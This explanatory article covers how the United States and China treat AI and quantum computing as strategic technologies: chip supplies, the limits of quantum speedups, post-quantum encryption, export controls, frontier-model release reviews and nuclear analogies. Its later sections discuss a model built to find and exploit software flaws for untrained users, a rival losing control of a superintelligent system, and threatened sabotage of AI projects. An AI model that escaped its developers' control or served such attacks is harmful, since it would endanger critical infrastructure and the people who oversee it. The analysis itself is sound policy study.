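# AI and quantum computing in great-power competition and national security planning

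## What AI and quantum computing are, and why governments pair them

Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing are separate technologies that the United States, China and the European Union now name together in their plans for economic and military strength. AI is software that performs tasks that used to require human judgement, such as interpreting satellite images, writing code or planning a series of actions. Quantum computing uses the behaviour of very small things, such as single atoms and particles of light, to perform calculations, and it could one day break much of the encryption that protects state and commercial secrets. Armed forces already use AI, but no country has built a quantum computer able to break the encryption in wide use today.

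### Frontier models and the chips behind them

Most of the strategic argument about AI concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for computing power, so which models count as frontier changes as models improve.

A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and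 building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also requires chips, and more of them if the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the computing and infrastructure spending of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

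An advanced AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic and feeds it data. Very few firms can make either part to the highest standard, and the United States restricts sales to China of the machines that print the densest circuits. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for its American rival Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, its output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting any they rent abroad,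 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

Chips are therefore the part of AI that one state can most easily withhold from another, but they do not alone determine how capable a country's AI is. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had assumed, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Algorithms cross borders more easily than hardware, and so do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and which a developer cannot recall after release. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. This inexpensive method, called distillation, spreads existing abilities but requires the stronger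 model to exist first. A country short of chips can follow the frontier fairly closely this way, but will find it much harder to take the lead.

### Quantum computers and their limits

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Measuring a qubit ends the superposition and gives either 0 or 1.

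A quantum computer with 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ numbers to describe, about a thousand trillion, one for each possible string of fifty 0s and 1s. These numbers are called amplitudes, and each one sets the probability of its string. A measurement yields only one string, and the rest is lost. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers build up before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this only for some problems. It is therefore misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once. Even *An Introduction to Military Quantum Technology for Policymakers* (Krelina, 2025), a careful guide written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the shorthand of many calculations in parallel.

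Quantum computers offer the largest speedups on problems with a hidden structure, such as a sequence that repeats at regular intervals. Without such structure, the speedup is much smaller. To find one marked entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer may have to check every entry, while a quantum computer needs roughly a thousand steps. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* describes a limit that theorists proved in 1998. If the input can be anything and a quantum computer solves the problem by reading it Q times, an ordinary computer needs at most on the order of Q⁶ readings, so the difference can be large in practice but is never exponential.

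Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) extended the point in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*. They showed, assuming a conjecture about polynomials, that an ordinary computer could imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only a modest increase in readings of the input. Both results concern the number of readings, not total running time, and they do not affect the large gains on structured problems. They are evidence against the idea that a quantum computer is a faster version of an ordinary one. The likely uses are specific: simulating molecules and materials, code-breaking, and perhaps some kinds of optimisation.

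Today's machines are not yet good enough even for these uses because qubits are fragile. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb them, and errors accumulate during a calculation. Quantum error correction spreads the information of one dependable qubit over many physical ones and detects faults without reading that information, but it requires a much bigger machine. Krelina reported in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (July 2025) that the most mature design, based on superconducting circuits, had reached hundreds of qubits, while silicon designs had around ten. No quantum computer had yet conclusively beaten ordinary computers on a practically useful problem, and it was unclear which design would prevail.

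### Quantum sensing and quantum communication

Politicians often speak of "quantum" as one thing. It covers three fields, and progress in one says little about the others.

Quantum sensing uses quantum effects to measure magnetic fields, gravity, time or motion very precisely. Atoms can react to very faint disturbances, which causes errors in quantum computing but makes them useful as sensors. Armed forces want these sensors to navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals and to find tunnels or submarines. Of the three fields, sensing is the closest to operational use, and Krelina notes that tests in military navigation and surveillance are already under way.

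Quantum communication sends information in quantum states, usually those of single photons. Its best-known use is quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared secret key and can detect an eavesdropper because intercepting the photons disturbs them. China and the European Union lead in deploying it, over fibre and by satellite. Their lead is not evidence that either is close to a code-breaking quantum computer, so a claim that a country "leads in quantum" means little unless it specifies the field.

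### Public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets over an open network. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In the RSA scheme, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the private key requires recovering the primes from their product, which ordinary computers cannot do in any useful time at the key sizes now recommended. Browsers, banks and ministries use RSA and a related family, elliptic-curve encryption, to agree on temporary keys and to sign documents and software. A large enough quantum computer could break both with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

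Specialists call such a machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). It matters even before one is built, because spy agencies can collect encrypted data today and store it until they can decrypt it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The main defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer.

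### Three terms from nuclear strategy

Writers on both technologies borrow heavily from the nuclear age, and three of their terms need definitions.

Deterrence means preventing an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. During the Cold War, for example, the United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons.

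Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. From 1960, the US Navy kept missile submarines on patrol that the Soviet Union could not have found and destroyed in a surprise attack.

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow. Partly in response, the United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, which left both sides facing more warheads than before.

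Better quantum sensors, and AI software that sifts their data, might one day expose hidden submarines. As a safeguard, US planners rely on a combination of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) concludes, "No single breakthrough defeats all three."

### How the two came to be listed together

The pairing of AI and quantum computing grew out of longer lists of priority technologies. In October 2020 the White House released a strategy for "critical and emerging technologies" that singled out AI and quantum information science among its examples. Inside Defense reported that the strategy listed 20 technologies, from agricultural technology to aircraft engines. China's Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2021, put AI and quantum information at the head of seven frontier fields. The White House (2024) kept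 both as separate entries in its revised list of 18 technologies, and both remain among the 14 areas in the August 2026 strategy. The US National Security Strategy of 2025 was more selective, naming only AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world.

In October 2023 the European Commission identified AI and quantum technologies as two of the four areas with the most pressing risk of sensitive technology reaching rival states. Alexander Blanchard and Michal Krelina describe this in SIPRI's *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026) and find that when policies address the two together, it is mostly to protect them from competitors.

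Otherwise governments treat them as "parallel but separate priorities". AI has its own law in the European Union, national institutes that test the most advanced models, and many international meetings, both civilian and military. Quantum computing seldom has its own rules. Governments cover it in broader quantum strategies and export controls, and most of the policy debate concerns encryption and the loss of leadership to rivals. Even the Quantum Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2026 discusses how AI could help run quantum computers but does not address most of the joint risks.

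Treating AI and quantum computing separately makes some sense because they are at very different stages of practical use. The White House's 2026 strategy makes AI one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea and space technology. For several military uses of quantum technology, White House planners note that specific implications "have yet to emerge but are on the horizon". Statements that mention both technologies together usually combine a claim about what AI can do now with a forecast about quantum technology.

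### Four views of the rivalry

Strategists disagree about what a great power should do about AI and quantum computing. Some hold that an early lead in both technologies is decisive because it brings a first-mover advantage that later arrivals cannot easily overcome. Others compare advanced AI to a "digital nuclear weapon" and look to deterrence for guidance. A third group thinks adoption matters more than invention, so the advantage goes to the country that uses the technology most widely in its economy and armed forces. Still others want the powers to restrain themselves, which raises the problem of how each party to an agreement can verify that the others are keeping it. Governments combine these positions. The White House, for example, seeks superiority in most fields but accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some.

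Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for a decisive quantum lead depends on when a quantum computer will be able to break today's public-key encryption, and on how much its owner could still read once rivals have changed their encryption. A joint lead in AI and quantum technology is worth more than two separate ones only if the technologies speed each other up. The nuclear comparison and the case for adoption both have to be consistent with what AI has done so far in war and intelligence. The argument for restraint depends on the security dilemma, and on whether leaders who talk of an arms race help to start one.

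## The view that leadership in both technologies decides national power

The most authoritative statement of this view is the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the yearly survey of threats that American intelligence agencies write for Congress (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It was the first edition with a section on technology, according to Kozlowskyj (2026) in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The section begins, "Leadership in emerging technologies is increasingly defining global power and influence." It puts AI and quantum information science, "especially quantum computing", at the centre of the contest between the United States and China.

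The agencies say the United States already leads in AI, but that other powers' progress threatens its "first-mover advantage". They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it aims to take over as the global leader by 2030. In quantum computing, they say early developers will give their countries "an extraordinary technological advantage" in breaking encryption and processing national security information. But they concede that no country has yet built a code-breaking quantum computer (CRQC), and they call the timeframe unclear because engineers still have to scale up the machines and develop software, materials and standards.

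Other proponents go further and stress the advantage of being first. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, wrote in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) that whoever first builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority". Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told OpenAI researchers that with AI "the most important thing is to get there first" (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*, 2026). Fitch argued that a country that quietly used AI to master fusion energy, or to build a $500 electric car, could "own the economy of the world".

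The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI and quantum computing confer large military and economic advantages.
2. Those advantages go to the country that gets there first.
3. The lead lasts.
4. A rival will not hold back.

If all four claims are true, a state that slows down will face a lasting disadvantage against its rivals. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and it differs between AI and quantum computing.

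### How large the advantages are

The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that it helps analysts make sense of very large datasets. These uses show that AI matters in war, but they do not show that the side with the better model wins.

A larger claim is that AI will speed up science itself. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster, so that the following decade brings a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans for its twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, sensor science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that boat's life. They wrote in February 2026 that there were still very few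 measurements of how much AI accelerates research.

For quantum computing, the claim about encryption has a firm basis in Shor's algorithm, but the claim about processing national security information is much weaker. The agencies support it by saying that qubits can encode exponentially more information than bits, but that does not make quantum computers faster at every task. They are not known to offer a large speedup for sorting intercepted messages or satellite images. The Commission's staff also suggest that quantum computers could predict where a conflict might break out, but they don't name an algorithm that would do it.

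The staff also use the term "quantum advantage" loosely. They write that the first country to achieve it "will be able to put at risk essentially all encrypted data". The term usually means beating ordinary computers at some task, whether or not the task is useful. The same paper describes such claims by Google and the University of Science and Technology of China, but neither group's machine can break the encryption in wide use. A planner who thought either machine could do so would conclude that the race was already over.

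### Whether the first country keeps its lead

Pruet and colleagues give two reasons why a small lead in AI could matter a great deal. First, frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the group that first reaches one important threshold would probably be the first to reach many. Second, a modest gain in some abilities, such as foresight, may suddenly produce a large gain in a state's power. Suppose that a tempting way to reorganise an army's supplies leads to disaster at the eighth step. A planner who can see seven steps ahead will fall into the trap, while one who can see nine will avoid it and can set similar traps for others.

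If AI's benefits instead grow smoothly with computing power, a small lead brings only a small advantage. Pruet and colleagues leave open which description is right, and none of the security experts they interviewed was confident they could predict the outcome.

The evidence so far better supports the claim that the leading country reaches new capabilities first than the claim that it remains the only one to have them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose performance it calls "near-frontier". It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen's foreword presents this as an accusation, but if the conclusion is correct, it is also evidence that rivals can acquire the leader's AI capabilities.

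*Two Loops*, a March 2026 working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that even successful limits on the computing power China can use to train AI models might not stop it from building advantages in manufacturing. Open models need less computing power to be useful. Chinese factories that adopt them produce industrial data, which developers can use to improve the next models, and this process depends less and less on having the best chips.

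The staff argue that a lead in quantum computing would last because the field is a race to solve new problems, not to refine existing products. But the winner would not necessarily stay ahead, because several designs are competing and the first success would show every other country which one works. To hold its lead, the winner would need to keep its methods secret, control essential parts, or use the machine to take something its rivals could never get back.

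The last of these is the most plausible. Once the owner of the first CRQC had decrypted its store of old messages, the victims could not make them secret again by changing their encryption. The owner's gain would depend on when the machine arrives and how far others have moved to post-quantum cryptography by then. The United States published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024.

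### China's plans and reasons

China's official documents support the premise that it will not hold back. In 2017, its State Council issued an AI development plan that calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and for China to become "the world's primary" centre of AI innovation or "a major" one, depending on the translation. That China aims to "displace" the United States is therefore an American interpretation, though a natural one, because China could hardly lead without overtaking the present leader.

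Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanised forces depend on engines and armour, "informatised" forces on networks that share data, and "intelligentised" forces on AI that guides unmanned weapons and helps commanders decide. The government's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and named AI and quantum information among the technologies spreading through the world's armed forces. It also acknowledged that the Chinese military had not finished mechanising and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "generation gap". Chinese planners thus justified their haste much as American planners do, by citing the risk of falling behind.

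In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party published its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan. It listed quantum technology first among the industries that are to become new sources of growth, and it called for the use of AI throughout the economy.

The Commission's staff describe China's quantum programmes as strongly shaped by American actions. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, China increased its investment in quantum key distribution. By August 2025 its network had grown to more than 10,000 kilometres and linked 80 cities. The network is less secure than its purpose suggests, because relay stations have to decrypt the keys and encrypt them again, and an attacker who got into one could read them.

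In 2019 Google announced that its quantum computer had outperformed ordinary ones. Around the same time, the United States restricted sales to Huawei and to supercomputing laboratories with military ties. Both events pushed Beijing towards quantum computing, partly because it might provide advanced computing that American chip controls could not block. By 2025 the staff judged that China was close to parity in superconducting quantum computers. A Chinese 100-qubit neutral-atom machine had gone to a subsidiary of state-owned China Mobile, and a buyer in Pakistan had ordered a second.

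China's quantum programmes also have weaknesses. Other laboratories have not replicated most of the reported results. Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum laboratories, and only two Chinese firms appeared in a 2025 list of the top 80 quantum computing companies. Pan Jianwei, China's best-known quantum physicist, acknowledged that the country "started late in quantum sensing".

None of this establishes that China is racing to build a code-breaking machine. The Commission acknowledges that it "presumes" so, and says China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Presuming the worst can be prudent when a mistake would do serious harm. But the presumption is poor evidence, because a lack of visible progress can be read as concealment, and so nothing China publishes could count against it.

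Chinese AI companies release many open-weight models. A government that thought power depended on keeping the best AI to itself would have little reason to encourage this. The House Homeland Security Committee considers the releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If so, Beijing is seeking AI leadership mainly by getting Chinese models widely used, which fits poorly with the idea of a race to keep the best AI exclusive.

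### Budgets

In the United States, private companies pay for most AI development. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 billion in American private investment in 2024 and add that the largest cloud companies were spending several times as much on computing infrastructure in 2025. The Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion. Quantum technology depends more on public money. According to the Commission's staff, the federal government spent about $5.1 billion on it between the passage of the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018 and the end of fiscal 2024. American quantum firms raised a similar amount in venture capital between 2012 and 2024.

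China announced a state-led fund of one trillion renminbi, about $138 billion, in March 2025. The fund covers AI, hydrogen energy and other industries as well as quantum technology, so comparing it with American spending on quantum research would be misleading. Britain promised £2.5 billion over ten years in its 2023 quantum strategy. The U.S. Intelligence Community counts Britain, Japan and the European Union among the powers spending billions to secure a first-mover advantage.

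The Commission has pressed Congress every year to act on this view. In November 2024 it proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI at least as capable as humans. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the proposal contained no specific investment strategy. A year later the Commission recommended a national goal called "Quantum First", for the United States to achieve a quantum computing advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. It asked for "significant funding", new laboratories and an institute for quantum software, but again did not specify an amount.

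The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers data and what it calls China's bid to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. It makes 30 recommendations and marks ten as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). In August, Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, had already called for a national data strategy. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) presented his proposal to Chinese readers as hype from a hawkish body.

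Critics of the administration say that its budgets contradict the threat assessment. Kozlowskyj argues that the government is cutting federal research while its intelligence agencies describe technological leadership as central to national security, and that adversaries could exploit the mismatch. The article gives no budget figures and wrongly credits the agencies with calling for more investment. The agencies described chip production as a national priority but did not recommend a budget. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* describes such an assessment as a "consensus-driven intelligence synthesis" that does not set out how the government will respond.

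The administration had set out its position in May 2025, when its budget request for the following year proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research at universities, by more than half while keeping the agency's AI and quantum research at existing levels. This answers the narrowest form of the criticism but not the broader one, because both fields recruit physicists and engineers whom other programmes train, and quantum computing also depends on progress in materials science. Level funding also falls well short of what the Commission asked for. Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, takes the broader criticism further, arguing that winning the technology race requires competing across the full range of technologies and does not depend on any single breakthrough.

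### Export controls

If a lead is decisive, it makes sense to deny rivals the means of catching up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in July 2026 urged the United States to slow China down as well as speed up its own progress (Magnier, 2026, *US must act quickly to counter China's growing tech progress, lawmakers told*). American chip policy has followed this approach only intermittently.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It banned exports of advanced chips to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and restricted exports of model weights for the first time. As Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, the restriction covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. In December it agreed to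 let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful chip Washington had ever cleared for that market, in return for 25% of the revenue.

Several experts in Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026* saw the sale as a break with earlier policy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the consensus for keeping the largest possible lead in chips had survived in Congress but collapsed in the White House. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project called this a myth, because Chinese developers can use the chips to train their own models while they work towards self-sufficiency. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security wrote that the administration had paused new restrictions to protect a fragile trade truce with Beijing. Whatever the motive, the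 sale suggests that the administration was not certain that a lead in AI decides national power, since it gave up part of that lead for a share of the revenue.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened Washington's position again by issuing a rule on remote access to American AI technology. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

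Since September 2024 the Commerce Department has also required licences to export quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits and sufficiently low error rates, along with some of the cooling equipment they need. It exempts sales to countries with equivalent rules. These controls can hurt China because its quantum computers rely heavily on imported cooling, optical and control components, as the Commission's staff note. But Chinese firms supplied the advanced lasers for the country's neutral-atom machine, and Beijing began looking for new kinds of computing partly because of earlier American controls. Controls may slow a rival while also giving it more reason to become independent.

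Export controls also work only if allies take part. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have important roles in supplying chipmaking equipment, and Winter-Levy doubts that they will bear the cost of restricting sales while the United States sells advanced chips to China. Cooperation can also fail for unrelated reasons. Kozlowskyj reports that a trade dispute stalled a technology agreement between the United States and Britain in late 2025.

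### Government control over American frontier models

In 2026 the United States began to control the release of frontier models made by its own companies, and the immediate cause was security. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required the national security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. The review takes up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

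Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic, and Anthropic withdrew both models from public use until 1 July. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law was a poor fit because a foreign user has only potential access to answers a model has not yet written, and the department had previously said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. The department might have had a firmer basis if it had listed model weights as a controlled item, but the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created that category.

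OpenAI soon accepted limits as well, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a wider launch on 8 July. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls has made the framework voluntary in name only. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model but warns that secret rules would let a president favour one company or political party over another.

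As the measures show, a government that believes technology is decisive has reason to see the best models early and keep them from rivals, but also reason not to delay them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. A 30-day review takes up little of an American lead of several years, but a noticeable part of a lead of a few months. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could still not establish which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented American companies from sharing them with allied governments.

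## The view that advanced AI is a "digital nuclear weapon"

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told technology companies and officials in Washington that it would not be "misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The Commerce Department had put export controls on two such models, Mythos and Fable, eighteen days earlier.

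The comparison can support opposite policies, depending on which part of nuclear history a speaker has in mind. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the bomb, which suggests that a country should develop advanced AI first and stay ahead. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, so extra warheads added little and the main task was to avoid a war. Ratcliffe uses the comparison to argue for keeping a lead, while others use it to argue that a race for the most powerful AI would end in sabotage or disaster.

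### Who has made the comparison

It is unclear who coined the phrase. Ratcliffe is the most prominent person to use it, but he said it had come up in conversations with the president's national security and economic advisers. The idea is older, and some people applied it to computer attacks that did not involve AI. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and the former CIA director Michael Hayden later compared the moment to August 1945. In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might need an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

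Experts and officials now regularly compare the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, to the birth of the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in November 2025 that in the new race "the weapons are algorithms instead of atoms". Some nuclear specialists have been less impressed by the comparison, as the title of PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project* suggests.

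Some news reports changed Ratcliffe's wording. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quoted it much as the CIA later published it. Insurance Journal (2026) combined it with another part of the speech, reporting that the "digital nuclear weapons" were "rewriting the reality of conflict". In the CIA's text, the second phrase describes advances in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together, while the nuclear comparison applies only to frontier AI models. The Russian state agency Sputnik told Chinese readers that AI would be comparable to digital nuclear weapons if people used it improperly. Ratcliffe set no such condition, and a translator may have misread the phrase "not be misplaced".

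Ratcliffe repeated the comparison on 5 December at a defence forum in California, according to Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the Associated Press. He said that nuclear weapons had given the United States an advantage that shaped world politics for decades, and that whoever won today's technology race would lead tomorrow's world. On the same day Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. She called instead for a global agreement, CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported.

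No comparable advocate applies the phrase "digital nuclear weapon" to quantum computing. Writers on code-breaking more often speak of "Q-Day", the day someone first has a working cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC).

### Three claims in one phrase

Calling AI a "digital nuclear weapon" can mean that it could cause mass harm, that it gives its owner coercive power over other states, or that governments should control it as they control nuclear weapons.

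Each of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence in the case of AI. A natural pandemic can kill millions of people but gives no government leverage over another. An oil embargo can put a country under great pressure without destroying anything. All three claims happen to be true of nuclear weapons. The damage a bomb does to a city is well known, so governments take threats to use one seriously, and bombs require rare materials that inspectors can count.

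### The case from Mythos

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises earlier surveys of AI risk for not explaining how a hostile AI would cause large-scale damage in practice. It describes one way this could happen, in which a military AI agent attacks the computers that essential services depend on. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, likewise treat AI-assisted hacking as a rival to physical force.

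The best-known version of this argument is *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), an essay that the defence website War on the Rocks published nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Krishnan concedes that no software flaw has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but draws the comparison because the makers of a powerful weapon may be unable to control it, and because the weapon changes who can coerce whom. A nuclear-armed state can extract concessions that once required defeating its opponent in battle. Krishnan argues that Mythos is likely to give almost anyone a kind of power that only the strongest governments used to have, because people with no security training can use it to break into systems overnight.

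This would upset American cyber strategy, which assumes that the main opponents are states. Under a doctrine called persistent engagement, American hackers operate continuously inside the networks of rival states. Those states' hackers do the same to American networks, and the mutual exposure keeps both sides fairly cautious. A criminal gang or a motivated amateur has no comparable networks for the United States to threaten.

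Krishnan also expects that the ability will spread quickly. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Other attackers built them into WannaCry and NotPetya, programs that shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and caused about $10 billion in damage. Those tools had at least begun in a classified programme, whereas Mythos came from Anthropic's product plan, and the company accidentally left information about it in a public data store before the launch. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model within six to 18 months.

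The essay makes a good case that AI can cause serious harm and a weaker one that it gives states coercive power. To coerce someone, an attacker has to show that the threat is real. A country can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but a hacker who reveals a software flaw to prove a threat helps the victim fix it. If the hacker keeps the flaw secret, the victim has less reason to believe the threat. Ransomware gangs avoid this problem by locking a victim's data before demanding payment. The DarkSide gang did this to Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021. It received a ransom of several million dollars, a much smaller concession than a change in a government's foreign policy.

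A capability that almost anyone can have would also do little to raise one great power above another. Krishnan calls the result "chaotic asymmetry", a world with more dangerous criminals and weaker governments. That is a reason to fear the spread of such models, but it resembles nuclear terrorism more than the American nuclear monopoly of 1945.

### Bracken's second nuclear age

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Paul Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, focuses instead mainly on how AI affects a world that already has nuclear weapons. The first nuclear age was the Cold War contest between two superpowers. In the second, more countries have the weapons and the old rules fit badly. Laird (2025), in *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives*, applies this framework to the present competition between the United States, Russia and China.

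Bracken expects the world to become more dangerous over the next 15 years, whatever policy Washington adopts and however the current wars end. New technologies are changing warfare, and AI connects many of them. Nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of strategic competition, including for second- and third-tier powers. Advanced technology is also reaching parts of the world that had little access to it before.

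Bracken argues that armed forces can now track targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as aircraft carriers, political leaders, submarines and many missiles. Until recently, nobody could do this reliably. Bracken compares the method to car insurance. American insurers offer a discount to customers who install a phone app that records how fast they accelerate, where they go and how many left turns they make. The insurer builds a pattern of life from these records and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Armed forces can follow a missile launcher in much the same way by combining satellites, drones, hacked phones and software that interprets images.

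The example makes the task look easier than it is, because the insurance customer agrees to carry the tracker and is paid to, while a missile crew can switch off its phones, deploy decoys and stay under cover. Bracken also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or counter it.

These points are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that it would give one country dominance. If a government fears that its hidden missiles are becoming detectable, it may put them on higher alert, even if its rival never gains a usable advantage. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without itself resembling a nuclear weapon.

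### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the most detailed attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that great powers would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

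The argument begins with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. Everyone might be in danger if the rival lost control of the system, and if the rival kept control, it could use the system against other states. The first state would fear for its survival in either case, so it would act before the project succeeded.

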